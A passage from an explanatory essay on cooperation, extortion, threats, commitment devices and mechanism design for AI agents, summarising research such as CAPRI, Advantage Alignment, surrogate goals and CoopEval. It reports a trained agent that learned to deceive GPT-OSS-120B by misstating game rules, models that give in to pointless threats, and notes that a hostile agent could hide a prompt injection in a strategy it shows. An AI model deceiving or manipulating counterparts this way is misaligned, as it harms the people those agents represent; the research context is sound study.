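
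Bob passes every safety test discussed so far. He gets more than his security level and more than if neither had cooperated, and each step towards cooperation was in his interest. An agent told to accept anything that benefits it will accept this outcome. Alice can only demand so much, because a higher multiple gives Bob less reason to cooperate. With a very high multiple, he would get barely more than 1.

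Bob can resist by refusing to cooperate, which lowers both their payoffs, in the hope that Alice will settle for a smaller multiple. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Resistance is pointless if Alice has fixed her strategy and will not reconsider it. A simple program with a fixed strategy may therefore be better at extortion than a sophisticated one that can revise its strategy.

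Extortioners do badly against each other, since each waits for the other to give in and both end up defecting. They would gain by recognising other extortioners and not extorting them, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would not last, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. Extortion may still work well on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the people knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and over half of the extortionate ones averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

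### Friendly rivals

An agent would ideally cooperate fully with others like itself, recover from mistakes and never let a partner come out ahead. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy that does all of this a friendly rival. Tit-for-tat would qualify if agents never made errors. With errors, the requirements seem to conflict, because an agent must forgive an accidental defection but punish a deliberate one, and the two look the same when they happen.

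Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to check every fixed strategy that remembers the last three rounds. There are about 18 billion billion of these, and roughly one in 2.6 million is a friendly rival. With a memory of two rounds, only 8 of 65,536 strategies qualify, and with a memory of one round, none do. They picked out an easily explained strategy, CAPRI, which has five rules:

- Cooperate as long as both sides have been cooperating.
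- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, and keep cooperating meanwhile.
- Punish a partner's defection by defecting once, then return to cooperation.
- Recover by cooperating again if either side cooperates during a spell of mutual defection.
- Defect in all other cases.

If both banks' agents had used CAPRI, the fault in week 2 would have done them very little harm. In week 3, the second agent would have withheld its list once while the first sent its own, and in week 4 both would have resumed sending their lists. Each would have betrayed the other once, so their scores would be level. An attacker can't exploit this forgiveness, because an agent forgives a betrayal only after the other side has accepted one in return. An agent following these rules needs to remember three rounds, because an attacker could lead one with a shorter memory through a cycle in which it lost repeatedly.

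A friendly rival is also safe in the earlier sense. In the long run, its partner can't betray it more often than it betrays the partner. With Axelrod's payoffs, this means that for every 0 it receives, it also receives at least one 5, so its average payoff can't fall below 1. Murase and Baek add that its owner can publish the strategy, since knowing it doesn't help an opponent get ahead and gives an honest partner a reason to adopt it too. That would suit AI agents that can inspect each other's code.

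It is less clear whether friendly rivals would spread on their own. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, simulated populations in which players copied successful strategies. When everyone played everyone else, friendly rivals had only a minor role, because simply being generous or simply being tough was usually good enough. Friendly rivals became dominant when players were divided into small groups, played only within their own group and occasionally copied outsiders. Players then had to be tough enough to survive inside the group and cooperative enough for the group to do well. Designers of AI agents can install CAPRI directly instead of relying on evolution.

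The guarantees apply to long-run averages, give distant rounds as much weight as early ones, and assume that mistakes are rare. They also cover mistakes an agent makes in its own actions, but not mistakes in how it perceives the other agent's actions. If one bank's agent sends a complete list and the other wrongly concludes that half of it is missing, the two no longer agree on which of them should punish the other.

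### Making a selfish partner's interests match one's own

Press and Dyson's algebra also produces fair strategies. If Alice sets her multiple to 1, she and Bob get the same long-run average score whatever he does, so he can raise his own score only by raising hers. Tit-for-tat is one such strategy.

McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2025), show how an agent they call an enforcer can learn from experience to offset its partner's gains, even if the situation changes from round to round. If the partner comes out ahead in one round, the enforcer should make up the difference, on average, through its later choices. Training compares successive pairs of rounds and adjusts two neural networks, one that chooses the moves and one that tracks the corrections, until the gains and corrections cancel out. The enforcer doesn't need to negotiate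 with its partner or know the partner's strategy.

In a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, McAvoy and colleagues trained an enforcer against 100 random opponents in turn, for about 100 rounds each. At first, an opponent could exploit it easily. After training, the two players' average scores were nearly equal against every possible opponent, ranging from about 1 each to about 3 each. The enforcer's strategy was now roughly tit-for-tat. A purely selfish partner would want mutual cooperation, which gives it its highest score, and a spiteful partner could at worst hold both players to about 1 each.

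This approach also leads to good outcomes that nobody has specified. In another game, each player could do nothing, make a small contribution that cost 1 and gave the other player 3, or make a large one that cost 2.5 and gave the other player 4. Two small contributions leave each player with 2, while two large ones leave each with 1.5. The enforcer aimed only for equal scores, which gave a selfish partner a reason to settle on small contributions, the better outcome for both.

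Good incentives don't ensure that the partner responds to them. McAvoy and colleagues paired enforcers with a simple selfish learner in a game where many rounds with nothing at stake separated the rounds that mattered. Average scores rose for both players over 100 runs, but in some runs the learner got stuck, although cooperating would have raised its score. The enforcer also has to stick to its strategy, relying on the partner's self-interest to raise both scores instead of trying to raise its own directly.

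### Teaching a language model to do both

Language models bring habits from their training to these games, and further training can remove the good ones. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they raise the agent's own reward. This unintentionally made several open models greedy in all three games, though some had cooperated more at first.

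One game, Trust-and-Split, required conversation. Two agents divide ten coins each round. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages, then each says how many coins it wants. They do best if they report their hands truthfully and give every coin to the winner. Each wins about half the time, so each earns an average of 50 per round. If both always demand every coin, they split the coins equally and average 27.5.

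To train agents that cooperate without being pushovers, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. It adds a second term to the usual learning rule. If the agent has recently been doing better than expected, the training reinforces moves that help its partner, and if it has been doing worse, moves that hurt its partner. The agent learns to return favours and punish greed without anyone writing a rule for it. These were the average scores per round:

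| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The Advantage Alignment agent gave up a little to the greedy agent, which scored 30.0 against it, but did far better than the unconditional cooperator did. It also somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 to their 37.1.

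Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B often gave in. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no such trick and learned to cooperate instead. This test is more demanding than a tournament against known strategies because the new agent was free to search for weaknesses.

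This is still only a test, and it doesn't guarantee protection against a cleverer attacker. The method was also unreliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different family of models failed. GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025, and newer models that reason for longer would probably not fall for a lie about rock, paper and scissors, though a lie about something harder to check might still fool them.

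### Strangers who meet once

All these strategies depend on future rounds. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that if two agents play once, or know exactly how many rounds they will play, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both defect in the final round because no later round can reward cooperation or punish defection. Cooperating in the round before is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The two banks avoid this as long as neither knows when the arrangement will end.

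Agents must also be able to recognise each other. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes a rule called out-for-tat, under which an agent stays with a partner only if both cooperated. This rule resembles the proposal's right to walk away, and it limits the loss to one betrayal per partner. But software can easily change its name, and a cheat that returns under a new one is treated as a new partner. The same problem affects risk capital. An agent that stakes 0.01 on every newcomer can lose 10 to an attacker with 1,000 identities. It could set a single budget for all newcomers, but the attacker could use it all up and leave none for honest newcomers.

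Larger groups make punishment less precise, because withholding help from one cheat may also hurt everyone else. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* extends friendly rivalry to groups, but notes that each player has very little control over the others. McAvoy and colleagues proved their results only for two agents.

Equal scores are a sensible goal only if the two agents are in similar positions. McAvoy and colleagues require a game in which the players could swap places without changing anything. A small clinic and a large hospital sharing records couldn't do that, so someone would have to decide what equal benefit means for them. This is a problem for *Gaming the future*, which questions whether different minds' payoffs share a common scale. Epsilon-safety avoids the problem because it refers only to the agent's own payoffs. CAPRI avoids most of it because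 it counts betrayals instead of comparing what they are worth.

Epsilon-safety still applies to a single meeting but allows very little cooperation. In the bicycle sale without escrow, the buyer's agent loses $65 if it pays and nothing arrives, and the seller's agent loses $50 if it ships and isn't paid. Suppose each is willing to risk an expected loss of $1. The buyer's agent can then pay with probability 1/65, and the seller's agent can ship with probability 1/50, so the sale goes through about once in 3,250 attempts.

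Some deals can be broken into many small ones. Two agents trading $65 worth of data could exchange it in 65 parts and stop at the first missing part, so neither could lose much more than a dollar. A bicycle can't be delivered that way, so an agent buying one from a stranger it will never meet again needs something outside its own strategy, such as escrow or another way to bind the seller's agent to its promise.

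## Threats and binding commitments

Escrow binds a stranger's agent to a promise, and similar devices can bind it to a threat. A threat can work even on an agent whose software is perfectly secure, because the threatener only has to make the consequences of refusing bad enough and may never need to touch the software.

### A threat against a secure agent

Suppose two shops could save $10,000 a year by sharing a delivery van, and their agents, A and B, are negotiating how to divide the saving. If they don't agree, neither shop saves anything. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two shops' gains, gives each shop $5,000 a year.

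A then announces that unless B signs by Friday, it will flood B's shop with fake orders. The attack would cost A 1 in computing time and B 6 in lost sales. If B believes this, having no deal now means −1 for A and −6 for B. Writing a and b for the two shares, Nash's solution maximises:

(a + 1) × (b + 6), where a + b = 10

The solution gives A 7.5 and B 2.5, which leaves each 8.5 better off than an attack would. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations like this, where threats can play a role.

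B prefers 2.5 to −6, so it signs. It does better than if it had never met A, so the deal also passes the test that compares it with no involvement by the proposer. B is worse off only compared with the 5 it would have got without the threat. The deal is voluntary by the definition in *Gaming the future*, because nobody has tampered with B's software and each fake order would be a request of the kind the shop is built to receive.

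In this example, A's share is always 5 + (harm to B − cost to A)/2:

| Threat | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Costs A 1, harms B by 6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Costs A 1, harms B by 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Costs A 1, harms B by 16 | 12.5 | −2.5 |

Security therefore helps. If B's shop installs a filter that catches most fake orders and cuts the harm from 6 to 1, the split returns to 5 each. The filter doesn't have to be perfect, because A gains nothing from a threat that would hurt B no more than it costs A. But the filter protects only against fake orders, and A could instead threaten a price war or an advertising campaign against B's shop.

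B could also prepare a matching attack on A. Each would then get −7 without a deal, and the split would again be 5 each. But if the talks broke down, the shops would now lose a combined 14 in addition to the saving.

So far the attack never happens, because both sides know all the payoffs and agree. Real threateners know less, and Sechser (2018), in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, compares them to poker players who can't see the other hands. If they knew how determined their target was, they could demand the most it would accept. Suppose A demands 7.5 and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B will refuse and be attacked. A then expects 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, more than the 5 it would get without a threat. B expects only 0.8. A gains from the threat as long as the chance of refusal is below about 29 percent, so a calculating agent may carry out many attacks.

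### Why the same devices serve promises and threats

If B refuses, A has no reason to carry out an attack that would leave it 1 worse off, so the threat works only if A has committed to the attack in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the power to make credible commitments "dual-use". A smart contract can protect a sale by returning the buyer's money if no receipt arrives by Friday, but it can also enforce a threat by releasing fake orders if no signature arrives by then. A marketplace could ban contracts that launch attacks, but many threatened acts are legal, such as cancelling an order or revealing a true secret.

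Extortion can also depend on a promise. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but a victim who doubts the files will be restored has little reason to pay. Hammond and colleagues point out that the crime becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. An escrow account that released the ransom only once the files were unlocked would solve this problem for the hacker, just as it does for the bicycle seller.

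An AI agent can be a commitment device because it can carry out complicated instructions after its principal has lost the power to stop it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a system deters partly because nobody can call it off, which also makes a false alarm so dangerous. Hammond and colleagues want humans to stay involved where the stakes are high, but they note that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene. Even when humans can intervene, their oversight may achieve little. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system in Iraq shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

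Compared with contracts, reputation somewhat favours promises over threats. An agent with a permanent identity can easily become known for keeping its word, but to become known for carrying out threats it must spend resources on attacks and escape punishment for them. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend unique identifiers for agents, though they accept that a powerful agent could still build a fearsome reputation.

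### Refusing to give in

B could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If A knows this, threatening would leave it with −1 instead of 5, so it makes no threat and B gets 5. If A doesn't know or doesn't believe it, A attacks and B gets −6 instead of the 2.5 it would have got by giving in. Against an A that would otherwise threaten, B gains 2.5 when the policy deters A and loses 8.5 when it fails, so the policy has to work about 77 percent of the time to be worthwhile.

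B can reduce this risk by refusing only as often as necessary. If it refuses 30 percent of the time, A expects 4.95 from threatening, slightly less than it gets by bargaining honestly. If A threatens anyway, B expects −0.05 instead of −6, so the policy is worthwhile if it deters A just over half the time. But B must know roughly how much the attack would harm A, and A must believe that B will actually refuse when threatened.

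Any such policy also needs a baseline for telling threats from offers. An agent that treats every hard bargain as a threat will lose good deals, while one that gives in to pointless threats can be exploited by anyone. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials some language models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer models may well recognize such threats as pointless.

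### Races to commit first

Stubbornness becomes dangerous when both sides adopt it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
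| **First driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the first driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the second does best to swerve and take 1 instead of −9. Each driver therefore wants to be the first to lock the wheel. A policy of refusing threats doesn't help, because if both drivers follow it, each can regard the other's locked wheel as a threat and refuse to yield, and they crash.

Hammond and colleagues call this a commitment race, a term from a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. In such a race, an agent can gain an advantage by committing before it finds out what the other side has done. A driver who locks the wheel without looking may win, whereas one who looks first has to swerve if the other driver's wheel is already locked. Careful agents therefore lose to hasty ones, which are more likely to commit to something foolish. In a large network, one triggered commitment can also set off others.

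Hammond and colleagues suggest designing agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. That would prevent some crashes, but commitments that are easy to renegotiate are less useful for enforcing honest promises.

### Surrogate goals

Instead of trying to stop threats, B's principal can try to make them harmless when someone carries them out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal, given to an agent to draw threats away from what its principal cares about. Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of a business that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a rival leaves the local market. The rival can prepare for this in four steps:

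1. It chooses an act that would cost the threatener as much as the advertisements but do the rival no harm, such as burning $100.
2. It instructs its agent to treat the burning of that $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements.
3. It makes this instruction credible, so that the threatener can threaten to burn money with the same chance of success.
4. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the money burns and the rival's business is unharmed.

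In the van example, suppose B again refuses 20 percent of the time. If B has a surrogate goal, A threatens to burn 1 instead of sending fake orders, and still expects 5.8. B's expected result rises from 0.8 to 2, because a refusal now leaves B with 0 instead of −6. A loses nothing, so it has no reason to resist this change, though it would have reason to resist B adopting a policy of never giving in. B also doesn't need to work out how likely A is to make a threat.

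The obvious weakness is that extortion still benefits A, which gets 7.5 whenever B gives in. A is also indifferent between the two threats, so it may threaten the real harm. B could make its agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but if A does not know about surrogate goals, that only increases the chance of a real attack.

Getting a language model to follow such an instruction is hard because burning money does no real harm, so the model may refuse that threat more often than a real one. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn its own money. They measured how often a model gave in to each kind of threat.

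Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a method with three separate prompts did much better. The first prompt checks whether the message threatens to burn money. If it does, the second translates it into the equivalent real threat. The third requests a response to the translation without mentioning surrogate goals, so the model has no hint that the danger is imaginary. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, matched the responses to real threats about as well as the three prompts did but had more side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, fine-tuning changed the models' choices by about 9 percent, compared with 1 to 5 percent for the three prompts.

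These results are encouraging for the target's half of the scheme. The experiment had no threatener who could choose between the two threats, so it didn't test whether surrogate goals redirect threats. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer negative advertisements with positive ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Safe Pareto improvements

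Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a commitment that makes the result better for at least one party and worse for none, however the parties would have played without it. It has to hold however they would have played because agents may disagree about what would have happened. In Chicken, tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver an average payoff of 3. But if each driver expects the other to swerve, both expect a payoff of 5 and reject the coin toss. Even a driver who expects to lose has a reason to claim to expect a win.

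Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by changing the payoffs without changing the contest. In their example, the second driver has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0 whatever the first does. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving is always better. Before playing, the two agree that each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they bind themselves to act on the combination:

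| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

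Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each driver's preferences between any two gambles stay the same. Each should therefore write "dare" exactly as often as they would have dared. Whatever they write, neither does worse than before. The agreement has to keep some penalty for two dares. If it gave both drivers 4 when both wrote "dare", writing it would become safe and both would always do it.

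Not every game allows such an agreement, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that giving the parties extra powers makes one possible more often. In randomly generated games, letting the parties pay each other substantially increased the number and size of the improvements. If the parties can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to what they write, an improvement exists in almost any game where their interests are not completely opposed.

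The method depends on agents playing the new game as they would have played the old one. Agents that care only about payoffs plausibly would, but a language model might respond differently to a gentler-looking game, as it might to burning money. Both parties must also be able to bind themselves, and if several agreements would help, they have to bargain over which to choose. The method also doesn't remove the bully's advantage, since a driver who always dares against a cautious opponent still gets 5.

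### A rule that rewards threats less

Another approach is to divide gains by a rule that rewards threats less. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post in a series on bargaining theory, criticises an older rule, the CoCo value, which sets payoffs through an imagined contest where each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. In that contest, A's attack would lower A's payoff by 1 and B's by 6. This shifts the difference by 5 in A's favour, so the threat raises A's share by 2.5.

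The series goes on to propose the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It asks how much each side could claim if it moved first and the other then simply did what was best for itself. For each move A might make, its claim is:

claim = largest total the two could then reach − most B could then get for itself

A and B each use the move that makes their own claim largest. Each side then receives half of the largest possible total, plus half the difference between its own claim and the other's.

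Suppose sharing the van saves each shop 5 directly. If A shares the van, the total is 10 and the most B can get for itself is 5, so A's claim is 10 − 5 = 5. B's claim is also 5, and each side receives 5. If A attacks while sharing, the total drops by 7 to 3 and the most B can get for itself drops by 6 to −1, so A's claim is 3 − (−1) = 4. B's loss of 6 lowers both figures equally and cancels out, so A's claim falls by the 1 that A itself loses.

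The protection is incomplete because A may be able to make its attack conditional on what B does. Suppose A will attack unless B hands over its saving of 5, and B has no comparable move. B's best choice is to hand it over, which leaves B with 0 rather than −1. The total is still 10, so A's claim rises to 10 and its share to 7.5, the same as under Nash's rule. But if A builds a weapon that would do 60 of harm, its share stays at 7.5, whereas Nash's rule would give it 34.5. The ROSE value thus still rewards some threats, but it removes the incentive to build ever worse weapons. Its inventor later reported a candidate rule that also resists conditional threats, though much of the theory was unfinished.

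A rule also needs enforcement. B can use ROSE to decide the smallest share to accept, but if A prefers Nash's rule, B has to refuse anything less and convince A that it will. This carries all the risks of any policy of refusal.

### Agents that read each other's code

Most of these answers require one agent to know how another will behave. Software agents can make this possible by showing each other their code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. Each party submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither party could do better by submitting a different one.

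This can make even the bicycle sale possible without escrow. Suppose both agents submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, send my half; otherwise, withhold it." The sale goes through and each side gains 15. If either submits a different program, the other withholds its half and the cheat gains nothing, so the agents don't need a court or future dealings to enforce the deal.

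Exact matching is fragile, since one extra space would prevent the sale. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced in 2014. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

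If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. The FairBots can thus prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove the statement itself, so both cooperate. Against a program that always withholds, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and withholds too. It is therefore safe from exploitation and can still cooperate with a stranger it will meet only once, as the proposal's second premise requires.

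However, readable code doesn't ensure a good result. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the original game remains one, because programs can ignore what they read. Two programs that always withhold are still in equilibrium, and so are many unfair divisions. If A's program will share the van only with a program that gives A 9 of the 10, B does best to submit a program that accepts those terms. Readable code makes demands as credible as promises, so the race to commit first now takes place when the programs are written.

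Understanding someone else's program is also hard. No general method can determine what every possible program will do. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A neural network's parameters are even harder to read.

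Language models have made the idea more practical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that models could write programs that examine an opponent's code and adapt to it. Lin and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite its program in response to another's, using scores and error checks as feedback. This method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, agents write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them.

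A model's judgement of another agent's strategy is less certain than a proof, though. A hostile agent could also hide a prompt injection in the strategy it shows. The model also needs evidence that the code it reads is the code that will run, and secure hardware can attest to this.

### Agents that simulate each other

An agent that can't understand another's code may still be able to run a copy and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to do this. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) gives an example in which Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she walks away, both get 0. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, both get 20, but if it cheats her, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Without simulation, Bob would send a robot that cheats,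 so Alice would walk away.

Suppose that simulating the robot costs Alice 5. Bob would always send a cheating robot if she never simulated it, but if she always did, he would never send one and she would be wasting her money. In equilibrium, she simulates 80 percent of the time and otherwise trusts the robot, while Bob sends a cheating robot 5 percent of the time. Alice's expected payoff is then 14 and Bob's is 20, both far better than without simulation, though she is still cheated 1 percent of the time. Cheaper simulation would reduce the cheating further, so an honest Bob has reason to make his robot easy to examine, or even to help pay for the test.

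Kovařík and colleagues caution that the results can differ outside games of trust. Threats are a likely case, because A could test demands on a copy of B's agent to find the largest one that B would accept. A could then make that demand without the risk of refusal, which is the main restraint on a threatener who can't run such tests.

Simulation has the opposite effect if B refuses threats. A sees the copy refuse every time, so it has no reason to make the threat. This removes the main objection to a policy of refusal, which is that it fails when nobody foresees it. B could get this benefit without revealing how little it would accept in an honest negotiation, by using sealed hardware or a zero-knowledge proof to show only that its agent refuses threats.

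## What mechanism design can and cannot deliver

Agents that read or simulate each other's code still have to agree on terms and hold each other to them. A marketplace can do part of this by setting the rules under which agents deal. Economists call these rules a mechanism. A mechanism turns what the parties report or do into an outcome, such as who gets the bicycle and at what price. Mechanism design is the search for rules under which self-interested parties will produce a good outcome. The proposal's third premise, that suitable rules can bring about mutually beneficial deals, is a claim about mechanism design.

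### A second-price auction

Suppose three agents are trying to buy the same bicycle for their principals, who value it at $80, $70 and $60. In a second-price auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their principals' valuations, the first agent wins, pays $70 and gains $10.

No agent can do better by bidding anything other than what the bicycle is worth to it, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. The first agent would win at the same price with any bid above $70, and would lose the bicycle with any bid below $70. The second agent could win only by bidding more than $80, and would then pay $80 for something worth $70 to it.

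This makes the auction incentive compatible, meaning that reporting truthfully is each party's best choice. The auction is also individually rational, meaning that no participant ends up worse off than it would be by not taking part. Losers pay nothing, and an honest winner never pays more than the bicycle is worth to it.

Individual rationality gives every agent the protection that a right to refuse is meant to provide, and incentive compatibility means that nobody needs to find out whether a bidder is honest. A second-price auction also helps agents that haggle badly, because a weak model that reports its principal's limit does as well as a strong one. In Anthropic's office marketplace, by contrast, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices.

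Bidding honestly in this auction is each bidder's best strategy whatever the others do. Economists call such a mechanism strategy-proof. A weaker kind of incentive compatibility requires only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest too.

Language models seem to respond to such rules much as the theory predicts. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied markets that pair participants according to the preferences they report. Agents tended to report truthfully under strategy-proof rules, and the rules worked closer to their designers' intentions than they do with people. The strength of these results depended on the model and the prompt. Agents sometimes misunderstood complicated rules or tried to outwit them, so simpler rules may be safer.

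### Four arrangements that make cooperation pay

Designers can also change a game that agents are already playing instead of writing a new one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four such arrangements, which they also call mechanisms. Their prisoner's dilemma pays each agent 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. The arrangements change this as follows:

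- Repetition keeps the same agents together, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner that never forgives a betrayal, cooperating brings 10 in total, while defecting from the start brings 3 + 4 = 7.
- Reputation gives each agent a new partner every round, who can see its recent record.
- Mediation lets agents hand their decision to a third party with a published plan. The mediator might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise.
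- Contracts attach payments to actions. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2, it ends up with 1 and the partner with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in any one-round game, all four arrangements can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the game. They do so in equilibrium, without relying on threats that the players would not carry out. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds, and the reputation records must reach back to the partners of an agent's past partners. In the proofs, the agents follow an agreed path and return to the original Nash equilibrium if anyone deviates from that path.

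The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements, so the agents still have to recognise the better, cooperative equilibrium and settle on it.

To find out whether they do, Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four games with each other, making more than 50,000 decisions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, and each had instructions to maximise its own points. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winner. A score of 0 means the result when everyone defects, and 1 the result when everyone cooperates:

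| Arrangement | Average with all models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, with an agent's own record only | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually became more common, as they might if users switched to agents that earned more. With no arrangement, GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated, and selection removed it. Under the other arrangements, selection favoured the models that cooperated reliably. This is the strongest evidence for the third premise so far, because competition between selfish agents improved the results.

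Reputation did surprisingly badly, which matters for a proposal that relies on it between strangers. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the agents had histories to read but no shared norm for interpreting them, so a past defection might have been a betrayal or a fair punishment for one. Tewolde also cautions that the study tried only one or two versions of each arrangement, and that better versions could change the ranking.

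The average for contracts also hides large differences between models. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", scored 0.557. Payments can move gains from one agent to another as well as create them.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

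*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts in a longer task. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, and moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. The players can promise to spend chips on each other's moves, but without a contract they failed to keep 32 percent of these promises on average.

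Letting the players first negotiate a contract in code raised their combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. The contract listed who would pay for which squares, and software made the payments automatically. On boards where neither player could finish alone, the wording of the contract made a large difference:

| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
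| Code | 79% |
| Ordinary language, interpreted by another model during play | 46% |

The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as those in code, roughly 1.3 for each player. Each player needed two, so they still had to trade for the rest. Players with a contract in ordinary language made fewer of these trades, and when they declined one, they nearly always said that the contract already covered their needs. An imprecise agreement was therefore worse than none, because it made the players stop looking for deals.

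On other boards, only one player could reach the goal alone. Code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Deals that left both players better off than playing alone were still hard to find, even though the weaker player had something to offer in return. An agent that strictly followed the proposal's rule would have rejected many of the contracts that the stronger players signed. Contracts that divided the final points had the opposite problem, since on 39 percent of these boards they allotted points to only one player.

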